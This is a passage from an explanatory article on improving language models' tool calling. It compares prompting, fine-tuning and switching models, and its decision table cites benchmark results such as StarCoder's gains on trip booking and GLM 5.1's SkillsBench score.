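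Fine-tuning also needs a separate test on tools that the training data barely covers. Xu and colleagues' fine-tuned models improved on trip booking but got worse on Google Sheets, and an average over all the tools would have hidden the decline. A simple remedy is to keep the original model for tools on which the fine-tuned model does worse.

Some developers can't switch to a commercial model because their data has to stay on their own machines, the constraint that originally motivated the 2023 study. They can still choose among open models, which can differ widely in performance. With skills, GLM 5.1 passed 58.4% of *SkillsBench* tasks, while MiniMax M2.7 passed 34.9%.

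| What the tests show | What to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model fails on the same requests | Improve the prompt, or check the test itself | GPT-4 rose from 6% to 69% on Google Sheets with demonstrations and a system prompt |
| The stronger model succeeds, and the weaker one gets names, formats or the order of calls wrong | Improve the prompt, starting with demonstrations | StarCoder rose from 7% to 82% on the home search |
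| The weaker model gets worse as the prompt or tool list grows | Shorten the instructions or retrieve fewer tools; fine-tune if it needs the whole list | Qwen3 8B did best with five tools before training and with 21 after it |
| Errors persist with a good prompt, the tools rarely change and there are many similar requests | Fine-tune on examples close to the real requests | StarCoder rose from 52% to 81% on trip booking, with fine-tuning and a system prompt |
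| Errors persist, but the tools change often or good examples are scarce | Switch model | Fine-tuning with 118 examples coincided with a sharp fall on Google Sheets |
| The model calls the right tools but can't plan or reason through the task | Switch model | On the robot arm, GPT-4 reached 81% and StarCoder 22% with the same demonstrations |
| A cheaper model matches the stronger one when both have the improved prompt | Switch to the cheaper model | GLM 5.1 scored 91.1 on the Tessl tasks and Opus 4.8 scored 92.7, at $0.89 and $3.26 per task |
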